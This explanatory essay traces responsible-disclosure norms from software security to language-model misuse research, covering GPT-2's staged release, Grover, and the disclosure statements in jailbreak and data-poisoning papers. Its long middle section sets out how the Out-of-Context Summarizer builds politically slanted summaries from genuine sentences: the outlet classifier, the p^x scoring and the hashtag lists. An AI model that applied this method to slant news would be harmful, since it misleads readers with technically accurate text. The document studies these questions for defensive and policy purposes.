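# Disclosure norms for language-model misuse demonstrations that only recombine existing sources

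## What is responsible disclosure, and how did it reach language models?

Responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure, is a practice from software security. Whoever finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the people who can fix it, and publishes the details only after a fix or an agreed delay. Researchers who show how someone could misuse a language model (a program that writes by predicting the next word, which it learns to do from large amounts of text) often cite the same practice when they explain why they published their method. This reasoning is harder to follow when their tool only rearranges sentences that other people have already published, because it is unclear what there is to disclose or what anyone could usefully withhold.

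### From flaw to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that a web page can crash a browser in a way that lets the page's owner run programs on a visitor's computer. The researcher tells only the vendor, the company or project that maintains the browser. The vendor's engineers reproduce the crash and write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. Meanwhile, both sides keep the flaw secret for a period called the embargo, which lasts as long as they have agreed or as long as the researcher's published policy allows. Once the patch is out and users have had time to install it, the researcher describes the flaw publicly so that other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

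Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, followed much the same early steps when it had Claude search the Firefox browser for flaws. One researcher reproduced the first flaw Claude found in a separate virtual machine, two colleagues checked it again, and the team sent a report to Mozilla, Firefox's vendor, with a patch that Claude had drafted. By the time the team filed the report, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla encouraged the team to send everything in bulk.

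Much of the detail in a disclosure policy concerns cases that go less smoothly. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer never answers, the company takes the report to an outside coordinator and publishes when the deadline runs out. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline shrinks to seven days. Even after a patch exists, the company generally holds back the full technical details for some weeks, because a patch protects only the people who have installed it. Anthropic (2026) also posts a cryptographic hash of each finding still under embargo on a public dashboard. The hash is a short string computed from the finding's details that doesn't reveal them. Once the details are published, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they match what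 the company recorded at the time.

Waiting to publish a software flaw makes sense because the flaw can be fixed in the meantime. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the same flaw on their own, so keeping it secret would not protect users for long.

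### The older quarrel

Responsible disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes it after a deadline, is a compromise between two camps. One camp wanted flaws kept secret, because any good description of a flaw can also be used as instructions for exploiting it. The other, called full disclosure, wanted researchers to publish everything immediately so that users could take precautions and vendors would be embarrassed into acting faster.

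Critics of secrecy usually call it "security through obscurity", meaning protection that depends on attackers not knowing how something works. A house key hidden under a flowerpot, for example, is safe only until somebody finds it.

Obscurity is sometimes sensible, though. Shevlane and Dafoe summarise the legal scholar Peter Swire's comparison of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, with military affairs. Software flaws are hard to hide, and news of a flaw prompts programmers to fix it, so openness tends to help the defenders. An army that published the location of its land mines would help its enemy and learn little from outsiders.

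People who accept the compromise still disagree about timing. According to Tech Brew, Google and Microsoft clashed in 2015 over a rigid 90-day limit after Google kept to it and publicly disclosed a flaw.

### How long an embargo lasts in late 2026

The usual disclosure deadline has been 90 days for years. As of early December 2026, it still applies at both Anthropic and Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, but both have announced plans to shorten it.

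Project Zero used to give vendors up to 90 days to fix a bug and another 30 for the patch to reach users. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced that rule on 13 November with a limit of 90 days from the date of the report, whether or not the vendor has fixed the bug. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

Anthropic is shortening its embargo on flaws that its models find, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027, the embargo will be 30 days if the severity is high or critical, and 45 days otherwise. Reports already in progress keep the 90-day embargo. The wait between a patch and the full technical details will drop from 45 days to 30.

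Both organisations reason that an embargo helps users only while nobody else finds the flaw, and that language models have made it much more likely that somebody will. Anthropic reports that separate parties are finding the same bug more often. Patches also reveal information, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to see what the vendor changed. Silvanovich now treats the time between a patch and its exploitation as roughly zero, and therefore sees no point in the extra 30 days.

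The schedule is gradual because vendors objected to an abrupt cut. They told Project Zero that it would expose users to flaws nobody had yet fixed, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Figures from Anthropic's dashboard partly support this worry. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. That share should rise, since patches always lag behind reports, but it is far lower than it would be if most fixes arrived within a month. Practice is also looser than policy, as some serious flaws that Anthropic reported more than 90 days ago are still unpublished, and the company has given their maintainers another 30 days.

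Even in software security, organizations relax the fixed deadline when a flaw has no quick patch. Anthropic negotiates a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for faults in a technical standard, and Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

### Terms for talking about misuse

A browser flaw is a mistake, whereas a language model that writes a convincing fake review is working as designed, but for a user its makers don't want to serve. Describing this kind of misuse therefore requires some extra terms.

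A misuse demonstration is a published experiment or tool showing that people can use a system to cause harm. An everyday equivalent is a locksmith's video showing how to open a popular padlock with a strip cut from a drinks can. Dual use means serving both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a cyclist who has lost a key can use bolt cutters to remove the lock, and so can a bicycle thief.

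Novel generation means producing new text, as a chatbot does when it drafts a letter of complaint about a late train. A recombining tool selects, orders or links existing material without inventing any. Film trailers are made this way, and a skilled editor can make a grim drama look like a comedy using only shots from the film. The Out-of-Context Summarizer, from 2021, is a recombining tool that works with sentences instead of shots.

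When AI researchers first argued in earnest about responsible disclosure, in 2019, almost all of them had novel generation in mind.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

On 14 February 2019, the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent text, though good samples often took a few tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Because of these risks, OpenAI withheld the trained model, the training code and the dataset. It published a technical paper and a much smaller model instead, called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and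 named cybersecurity and biotechnology as fields with long experience of such decisions.

The idea of releasing the model in steps came later. OpenAI announced it in May 2019, together with a plan to share the larger versions privately with selected partners. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe the full sequence. (OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower figures for the same models, such as 117 million for the smallest.)

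| Date in 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a stronger detector |

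Solaiman and colleagues say that the nine-month delay gave researchers a chance to reduce the risk of misuse and gave the public time to get used to trusting what it reads a little less. Unlike in a software embargo, no vendor was using the time to write a patch. OpenAI used it to study the model with four outside partners, including Cornell University and a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies.

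OpenAI also monitored for misuse by watching websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and by speaking to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. Its staff found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse on any forum that they could see. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed much of this discussion to the press coverage in February. When OpenAI released the last model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

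This evidence is limited because public forums show what amateurs are doing. Solaiman and colleagues say that criminal groups and states are much harder to monitor, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2. The monitoring also took place while OpenAI was still withholding its largest model from the public, so it could reveal little about how people would use that model.

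The partners' experiments gave more cause for concern. The Middlebury group trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies, and it produced synthetic propaganda for each. At Cornell, people rated the credibility of the model's news stories at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI saw the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest model, since it added little to what was already public. OpenAI's new detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's output, which the company thought too low for the detector to work alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need between 99.9 and 99.99 percent. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the detector was also dual use, because anyone with a copy could practise evading it.

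### Grover, a generator published as a defence

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, drew on computer security more openly. It used threat modelling, in which security engineers work out what an attacker would want and could do, then plan defences against it. The researchers built a model called Grover to write fake news. Given a headline, a publication, a date and an author's name, Grover writes a matching article. Online raters gave human-written propaganda 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and gave 2.42 to the versions Grover wrote from the same headlines and bylines.

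The researchers then turned Grover into a detector. They gave it and several rival models 5,000 Grover articles to learn from, along with genuine news, and had each model sort new articles into human and machine writing. Guessing would be right half the time. Grover was right 92 percent of the time and the best rival 73 percent. (The paper's breakdown by model size puts the best rival nearer 70 percent against the largest version of Grover.)

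Accuracy depended a good deal on the relative sizes of the detector and the generator. When they were equally large, accuracy was 90 percent or slightly higher. The largest Grover detected articles from smaller versions more than 98 percent of the time, while the smallest detected articles from the largest only 71 percent of the time. The detector also needed examples of the generator's articles. With only a handful from the largest Grover, accuracy was close to chance, but it rose to about 78 percent when the researchers added articles from a weaker Grover to the training set. That result could be read as an argument for publishing even weaker generators.

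Zellers and colleagues explained why Grover was good at detecting its own articles. A generator of this kind usually picks each word from among the most likely candidates and never uses the long tail of improbable ones, whereas human writers sometimes do. Over a whole article, this leaves a statistical trace that a detector using the same word probabilities is well placed to pick up. Sentences copied from a real newspaper would not carry the trace, because it comes from choosing new words, so this defence does not work against a tool that recombines existing text. Zellers and colleagues also noted that their detectors rely on such patterns and do not weigh evidence, as a human reader does when judging whether a story is true.

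Grover's developers concluded that keeping generators private would leave people with little recourse against an attacker who had one. Rowan Zellers argued this more fully in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. He wrote that Grover was not yet good enough to do much damage, because its articles were easy to detect and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep it on message. He added that anyone serious could train a similar model for about $35,000. He also argued that researchers working on defences needed the model itself, because an online demo would either fail to stop abuse or get in their way.

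Even so, the team released its work in stages. In June 2019 it made the code and the smaller models public and sent the largest model to more than 30 research teams that had applied for it. Zellers was unhappy with this arrangement, which took a lot of time and followed rules the group had made up. Zellers wanted the field to agree on norms that would discourage people from releasing attacks without defences. Some months later the team released the largest model too, reasoning that other groups had by then published large models of their own.

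A finding from the same year counts against part of their argument. OpenAI's detector, which was about 95 percent accurate, used RoBERTa, a model that cannot generate articles and is designed differently from GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues noted that this partly contradicted the Grover result. A defender may need many samples from a generator but not the generator itself.

### The students who rebuilt GPT-2

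OpenAI had said in February that other researchers could reproduce its work, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, most of which did not release their models.

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a replica of GPT-2 at its full size of 1.5 billion parameters, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted the published Grover code and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset from the description in OpenAI's paper. Their model performed about as well as the original on most of their tests. They estimated that the computing, which Google supplied, would cost $50,000 at cloud prices. Neither student had worked on language models before, and they wanted to show that if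 they could replicate the model, so could many people with worse intentions. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that their copy of the dataset was being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, promised in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* to publish a full-size replica of GPT-2 on 1 July 2019 unless somebody offered a convincing reason not to. Solaiman and colleagues report that conversations with other researchers changed Leahy's mind.

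Opinion on OpenAI's staged release stayed divided. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had achieved little in this case because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which included OpenAI as a member, called it a useful experiment because it got people to debate the details.

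### What each side took from software security

OpenAI borrowed the procedure when it held back the dangerous part, told a few trusted outsiders first, and published the rest later. Its private agreements with research partners resemble the confidential report to a vendor, and the months between releases resemble an embargo. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported holding back without relying on the software precedent. It argued that fake media had become easy to make and that people now relied heavily on social media for the truth.

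People who wanted models released borrowed arguments from software security. One was that attackers will get hold of the knowledge anyway, which both the Grover team and the Brown students argued about models. Another was that defenders need to study an attack before they can stop it. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one later in 2019, he granted the danger but said that it made openness more necessary, as in "information security research". Gokaslan criticised the length of OpenAI's embargo, telling Shevlane and Dafoe in an interview that software researchers often wait only about a month.

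Others borrowed the vocabulary of security without taking a side. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of the teaching organisation fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). In security, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the vendor has had time to fix it. Howard made the case for release because few people had yet argued it carefully, but he did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

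Shevlane and Dafoe observed that the ideas borrowed from software security especially suited advocates of prompt and full publication, though they later questioned whether the software analogy holds for AI at all. By November 2019, OpenAI was also using one of those ideas. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the company could no longer rely on "security through obscurity" because it had already described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, so a motivated group could rebuild the largest model even if OpenAI didn't release it.

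## How does a tool that only recombines valid sources work?

The Out-of-Context Summarizer, built at DePaul University in Chicago two years after GPT-2 and Grover, writes no new text, unlike those models. *"TL;DR:" Out-of-Context Adversarial Text Summarization and Hashtag Recommendation* (Jachim, Sharevski and Pieroni, 2021) describes how it selects a few sentences from a news article that make the article look more liberal or more conservative, in the American sense, than it does as a whole. The sentences stay as the journalist wrote them, so a suspicious reader who checks the original will find every sentence there. The researchers imagined a troll, someone who posts to provoke or mislead, putting these summaries on Twitter or on Parler, a lightly moderated social network.

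An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source, while an abstractive summary uses new wording. Extractive summarisers are old and fairly simple. Jachim and colleagues added a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to an existing design to steer which sentences the summariser picks.

### Teaching a classifier to tell two outlets apart

In February 2021 the researchers ran a short script that followed links on two American news sites, Vox on the left and Breitbart on the right, and saved the article text. Neither site had a paywall or a login, and neither blocked repeated requests from the same address. Labelling took no work because the researchers treated every sentence from Vox as liberal and every sentence from Breitbart as conservative, whatever its content.

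A classifier takes numbers as input, so the next step converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, with one entry for each word and each phrase of two or three words. The entry is zero if the word or phrase is absent from the sentence. Otherwise, the entry is larger for terms that are rarer across the collection, so "filibuster" gets a larger entry than "year". This weighting is called TF-IDF. It captures almost no word order beyond the short phrases.

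The two outlets rarely supply equal numbers of sentences, and a classifier trained on far more sentences from one can score well by nearly always predicting that outlet. Jachim and colleagues corrected for this with SMOTE, a standard method that creates extra examples for the smaller group by taking points between the real ones. These extra examples are lists of numbers that never become sentences, so the tool still invents no text.

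The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers and trains on a different random sample of the data. Together, the trees produce a probability, *p*, that a sentence came from a given outlet. The researchers chose this method because it is fast and works acceptably well without adjustment, which suited the unskilled users they had in mind.

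Since the labels come from the outlets, *p* measures how closely a sentence resembles Breitbart's or Vox's articles. Political leaning is only one possible reason for a resemblance. Jachim and colleagues tested the classifier on a one-sentence complaint they wrote themselves, that the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's "terrible green new deal" would destroy a way of life. The classifier gave it an 87.8 percent chance of coming from Breitbart. The words "life" and "way" contributed most, well ahead of "terrible" or the congresswoman's name. The researchers acknowledged that the classifier also picks up the outlets' house styles and random quirks of the sample.

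### Scoring the sentences

The user now gives the tool an article from a third outlet. For each word in a sentence, the tool counts how often that word appears in the article, then adds up the counts to get the sentence's total, *T*. If "election" appears 12 times in the article, each sentence containing it gains 12 points. Ranking sentences by *T* alone gives an ordinary extractive summary. This method assumes that sentences full of the article's most frequent words are close to its main subject.

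To slant the summary, the tool multiplies *T* by the probability *p* raised to a power *x*, which the user sets:

score = *p*ˣ × *T*

Suppose sentence A has a total of 40 and a 0.8 probability of coming from Breitbart, and sentence B has a total of 60 and a 0.6 probability. B is closer to the article's main subject but sounds less like Breitbart.

| *x* | Score of A | Score of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
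| 0 | 40 | 60 | B |
| 1 | 32 | 36 | B |
| 2 | 25.6 | 21.6 | A |

At *x* = 0 the classifier has no influence. At *x* = 1 it narrows the gap between A and B without changing their order, and at about *x* = 1.4 A overtakes B. Jachim and colleagues added the exponent because multiplying by the plain probability shifted the summaries too little. They also pointed out that a troll could raise *x* gradually so that regular readers wouldn't notice the slant growing.

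The liberal summary uses the probability that a sentence came from Vox, which is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. At *x* = 2, the scores are 1.6 and 9.6, so the tool selects B. The same article at the same setting therefore gives one audience sentence A and the other sentence B.

Long sentences have an unfair advantage in this scheme, because each extra word adds to *T*. The tool can therefore also apply a length weight, which for a sentence of *l* words is

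weight = 1.1 − *l*² ÷ 2048

with anything above 1 cut to 1 and anything below 0 raised to 0. Sentences of up to 14 words keep their full score. A 30-word sentence keeps about two thirds of it, and a sentence of 48 words or more scores nothing. If A had 14 words and B had 30, A would already win at *x* = 1, by 32 to about 24. The weight also helps when the software misses a full stop and treats two sentences as one. It is optional, and at least one of the published summaries contains a sentence of 53 words. Either the researchers had switched the weight off for that summary, or the software had split the sentence after the abbreviation "Feb."

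Finally, the tool joins the highest-scoring sentences together. On the researchers' modest equipment, this took a few seconds at most.

### Hashtags that a person finishes

The tool also lists 15 words from which a user can make hashtags. It looks for words that are frequent in the article and that one of the two outlets uses more than its share. Suppose the two outlets' articles contain 100,000 words in all, 40 percent of them from Vox, and "workers" appears 200 times. If both outlets used the word equally, 80 of those uses would be in Vox. If the real number is 130, the surplus is 50, and an article that uses "workers" six times gives it a score of 300. (Jachim and colleagues also describe multiplying by the word's importance to the classifier, but the formula they print leaves this out.)

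The tool produces only single words, which a person has to combine into hashtags. From the liberal list for one article, which included "workers", "support", "American" and "crisis", the researchers made #WorkersSupport and #AmericanCrisis. They left this step to people partly so that users would feel some ownership of the result, and noted that it makes the hashtags harder for defenders to predict.

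It also lets in material that is in neither the article nor the list. For the conservative summary of an article about COVID-19 relief, the tool offered "democrat" and "senate", and the researchers added accusations of their own to suggest #CorruptDemocrats and #SenateCronies.

### One article, two summaries

The paper's clearest example is an article from The Hill, a Washington political news site that Jachim and colleagues treated as centrist. The article argued that Congress should provide steady funding for elections.

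The liberal summary praises election workers and explains that charities and businesses filled some of the gaps after Congress failed to agree on emergency money. It then argues that paying for elections should not be up to businesses, nonprofits or rich individuals, and ends by calling on both parties to provide enough funding. The conservative summary opens with an oath that members of Congress take and says that safe, well-funded elections are their responsibility. It adds that the need for federal help was obvious by the spring of 2020, and ends with the critical role that private donors played that year.

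The summaries differ mainly in how they treat private money. The liberal one keeps the author's objection to it. The conservative one drops the objection and ends by crediting the donors, so someone who read only that summary could think the author approved of private funding. But the conservative summary also asks for robust federal assistance, which is not a typical Breitbart position. Jachim and colleagues conceded that neither version is conspicuously partisan, and saw this as an advantage for a troll because it raises no suspicion. They describe the Summarizer as slanting a neutral article, but this article's web address marks it as an opinion piece. That gave the tool more to work with, since opinion writers often concede a point to the other side, and a selective summary can put that concession last.

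The result for the COVID-19 relief article was less tidy. Its conservative summary focuses on the near party-line votes and contrasts them with the bipartisan relief of the year before, a recognisable Republican complaint. The liberal summary mentions the $1,400 cheques and the extra unemployment pay, but it opens with Golden's objection to the size of the bill, without explaining that Golden was the only House Democrat to vote against it.

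The researchers also ran the tool on their own paper and printed the results as two conclusions, one liberal and one conservative. The "liberal" conclusion explains what kinds of summary the tool makes and what else an adversary could train it on, and nothing in it is liberal. Some sentences in any text will rank highest, so the tool will produce a left and a right version even of a text that isn't political.

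### What the accuracy figures measure

Jachim and colleagues ran the procedure on three sets of articles. The last set came from BuzzFeed News, which they placed on the left.

| Articles summarised | Breitbart sentences collected | Vox sentences collected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 from The Hill, on politics | 5,020 | 3,561 | 93% | 93% |
| 124 from The Hill, on COVID-19 | 693 | 23,089 | 79% | 99% |
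| 30 from BuzzFeed News | 3,934 | 1,637 | 87% | 88% |

For Breitbart, precision is the share of sentences labelled "Breitbart" that came from Breitbart, and recall is the share of all Breitbart sentences that received the label. The table shows each measure averaged over the two outlets.

To get these numbers, the researchers set aside a tenth of the Vox and Breitbart sentences and checked how often the classifier assigned them to the right outlet. The test involved no summaries, although the abstract presents the results as the tool's performance at summarising articles and taking them out of context. The researchers could not have run this test on articles from The Hill, because neither Vox nor Breitbart would be a correct answer. The 93 percent precision therefore shows that the two outlets are easy to tell apart, but not whether a summary misleads anyone.

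The test was probably also rather easy. The researchers counted the test set in sentences, so unless they kept all of each article's sentences in either the training set or the test set, the classifier will have been trained and tested on sentences from the same articles. Names and topics would then reveal the outlet.

The averages obscure the weakest result, a precision of only 58 percent for Breitbart on COVID-19. The test set held 78 Breitbart sentences and 2,301 from Vox. The classifier found all 78 Breitbart sentences, but it applied the Breitbart label to about 134 sentences in total, so about 56 of them came from Vox. That is only 2 or 3 percent of the Vox sentences, but because Vox outnumbered Breitbart by about thirty to one, even a small error rate put many Vox sentences under the Breitbart label. (With 56 mistakes, overall accuracy would be nearer 98 percent than the 99 percent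 in the paper, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.) SMOTE had balanced the training data but not the test data. Jachim and colleagues concluded that conservative summaries about COVID-19 were more likely to include liberal sentences by mistake.

The one measurement of the summaries themselves used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that scores text by counting words in set categories. On its scale for emotional tone, where a score below 50 is negative, ordinary summaries of the political articles from The Hill scored 49.0, liberal ones 49.6 and conservative ones 46.3. For the BuzzFeed articles, the liberal summaries scored lowest instead, at 19.5, compared with 22.3 for the conservative ones and 27.5 for the ordinary ones. The differences are mostly small and follow no consistent pattern, and a word count can't show whether a reader would notice a slant.

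The researchers did not show the summaries to any readers, and listed experiments on users' reactions as future work. They established that the sorting and selecting can run automatically, with free software and a few hundred web pages. Psychologists and communication researchers have better evidence on the separate question of whether true material can mislead when someone selects it for that purpose.

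### Where recombining ends

Jachim and colleagues built only the version that copies sentences, but they also described what an adversary could do next. They used advice from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, about allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines to show how a summary can move in small steps from copied sentences to fabrication.

The starting summary has two sentences: "People who had a severe allergic reaction to their first shot should not get a second shot of the same vaccine. Anyone who cannot avoid a delay can have the second dose up to six weeks after the first."

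An adversary could then shorten the sentence about allergic reactions to an email subject line stating that the CDC recommends not getting a second shot of that vaccine. Every word is the CDC's, but removing the "if" clause turns advice for a small number of people into advice for everybody.

The next version merges sentences from several CDC pages, adds symptoms and emergency treatment, and also drops the condition. It describes a severe reaction as something that happens within four hours of the first shot, then gives the recommendation against a second shot in a separate sentence. Jachim and colleagues call this version abstractive, and some of its wording does differ from CDC's. In CDC's *What to Do if You Have an Allergic Reaction*, symptoms "may include" hives and swelling, while in the merged text they "could include" them.

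The next changes are word swaps. The researchers suggested replacing "interval" with "abstination", apparently meaning abstention, and the hashtag #COVID-19 with #COVIDIOT. The last change is an invented clause claiming that allergic reactions had killed several people in Florida. Jachim and colleagues classed this as fake news and condemned it.

Strictly speaking, a summary stops being a recombination at the first word that none of its sources contains. In this example, that word appears somewhere in the merged version, but the meaning had already changed one step earlier, when the "if" clause was removed. So whether the wording is copied or new is a poor guide to whether a summary is misleading.

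Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often summaries made of copied text go wrong unintentionally. People checked 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, produced by 16 extractive systems, and found at least one problem in 30.3 percent. Most of the problems were words left without their context, such as a "he" or a "but" that depended on text the system had omitted. Some summaries created a false connection. One article said that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest, then that climbers leave thousands of pounds of rubbish there, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to go and collect it. One system omitted the sentence about rubbish, so its summary implied that the team was going because most climbers fail to reach the top. A further 4.9 percent of the summaries had none of these problems but were still misleading, for example because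 of a biased selection.

The Summarizer's own output has the same unresolved references and connectives. The conservative summary about election funding begins by saying that members of Congress, "however", take "such an oath", and a reader never learns which oath or what the contrast is. These flaws may make a summary look careless, but defenders can also use them to detect one. Zhang and colleagues built an automatic check for them that matched human judgement better than five existing measures did, although none of those measures had been designed for extractive summaries.

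*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes inclusion bias, where a summary systematically leaves out certain groups, from hallucination bias, where it invents or misattributes statements. The Summarizer works entirely by inclusion bias, so a check only for invented statements will pass everything it produces.

### What general models can do now

In 2021, a slanted summariser needed a scraper, a classifier and a scoring formula. Anyone can now ask a general-purpose language model for a summary that leans left or right, and the model will select and reword the material.

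Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, tested how well this works. They had nine models summarise 1,000 news articles in about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), with instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged which way each summary leaned. When asked for a left-leaning summary, Grok 4 produced a recognisable one 95 percent of the time and GPT-5 did so 89 percent of the time. For right-leaning summaries, the rates were 83 and 61 percent. None of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, succeeded at leaning right more than 17 percent of the time. Most of the failures were judged centrist.

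These rates measure whether a model can recognise the slant, so they share the main weakness of the Summarizer's figures. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the nine models tested, so it judged its own summaries along with the rest. In 2021, Jachim and colleagues needed more than 8,000 labelled sentences to slant political articles, whereas Kennedy and colleagues needed only an instruction and three examples. However, the models Kennedy and colleagues used wrote new sentences rather than recombining existing ones. A user could tell a model to copy sentences word for word, but they did not test that.

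When nobody asks for a slant, models often make political articles more neutral, the opposite of what the Summarizer does. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American political articles from the summary features of Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. Of the ideologically slanted articles, 30.8 percent received a more neutral summary, while only 2.6 percent of the neutral articles received a slanted one.

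The softening was uneven, however. Summaries toned down 41.2 percent of the articles that favoured Republicans, but only 22.6 percent of those hostile to them. For Democrats the two figures were nearly equal, at 34.9 and 33.3 percent. Xia and colleagues thought this might simply reflect how journalists express praise and hostility in the original articles. Either way, people who read only the summaries get a different balance of opinion from people who read the articles, though no one planned it. The study labelled slant mainly with a model, which agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on a small sample, and it did not measure effects on readers.

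Xia and colleagues also checked accuracy by comparing each sentence of a summary with the article. In an average summary, the article fully supported 82.8 percent of the sentences. The Out-of-Context Summarizer would score close to 100 percent on such a check, however high its user set *x*.

Other studies suggest that the neutral tendency depends on the model and the task. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined framing, which means presenting facts to favour one interpretation, in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, mostly written by models that are now several generations old. About 53 percent of the human-written summaries of political news framed the story, and nearly all the more capable models did so more often than the human writers.

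Summarising several articles at once is closer to the Summarizer's merging step, because the model has to choose between sources as well as sentences. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, gave 13 open models sets of left, centre and right articles about the same event and asked for one comprehensive summary. The models consistently gave centrist material too little space and partisan material too much. Larger models weren't reliably fairer, and mid-sized ones often did best. Some prompts that asked for fairness improved the political balance, but in all three model families the summaries then left out more of the people and organisations named in the articles.

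## What does the standard disclosure statement claim, and what do audits find?

In 2019, OpenAI and the Grover team explained at length why they were releasing or withholding a model. Researchers who publish an attack on a language model, or a way to misuse one, now often explain such decisions in a paragraph near the end of the paper. These standard disclosure statements draw on the same few claims. Two audits let us compare some of those claims with what researchers report having done.

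### The claims

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) give a fairly complete example in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, a paper about tampering with the data that language models learn from. They start with the benefit to defenders, saying they want to make such models "more secure against adversaries". They concede that releasing the attacks "does pose hypothetical real-world dangers", but give three reasons for accepting the risk. They experimented only on open-source models and datasets, so they did no direct harm to users or companies. Anyone trying the method on a commercial system would still face obstacles. They also sent an advance copy to the people and organisations behind many popular models, to give them time to consider safeguards. They conclude that publishing is "both ethical and responsible".

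Other authors say that disclosure helps defenders by publicizing weaknesses. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) report that researchers in this field generally justify their work by the need to "raise awareness" of newly found weaknesses. The related claim that secrecy would protect nobody comes from the old debate in software security over "security through obscurity". Lent and colleagues give the usual arguments against secrecy: it is hard to maintain, conflicts with scientific openness, and "creates a false sense of security".

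Authors also argue that attackers would get the knowledge anyway. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey of published attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) say their work helps defenders more than adversaries, because adversaries are "willing to read several dozen papers in any case".

Some authors say they have withheld the dangerous part. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) studies jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse. It omits the exact prompts that worked because they could give "operational uplift", or practical help, "to adversarial users without commensurate research benefit".

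Three of these claims are about what the authors did: experimented only on open-source models and datasets, warned the vendor, or withheld the details. Readers can ask when the warning went out, or check whether the details are online. The other claims are predictions about how attackers and defenders will behave, and readers usually can't tell from the paper alone whether they are right.

Some of the claims are also hard to reconcile. If attackers would find a method anyway, withholding the details protects few people. An author might answer that only experts would find it, but then the statement needs to specify which attackers it is about.

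### "Nothing new"

Another claim is that the paper contains nothing an attacker could not already have known. Two statements from 2026 rely on it heavily.

In March, Owiredu-Ashley described jailbreaks of models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies maintain their models and could have received a report, but the author told none of them "because no novel technical vulnerability was identified". Earlier papers had already covered these general types of jailbreak.

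This reasoning is about the type of jailbreak, but the decision to withhold the prompts was about their exact wording. By withholding it, Owiredu-Ashley treated the wording as something attackers did not yet have and could use. The vendors did not have it either, and they might have used it to test a fix. The author offered the withheld material to researchers on request and published the rest of the testing framework, acknowledging that it is dual-use but expecting mainly defensive use.

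In software security, a second report of a known bug adds little because the vendor is already working on a patch or has released one. But these types of jailbreak still worked even though they were publicly known.

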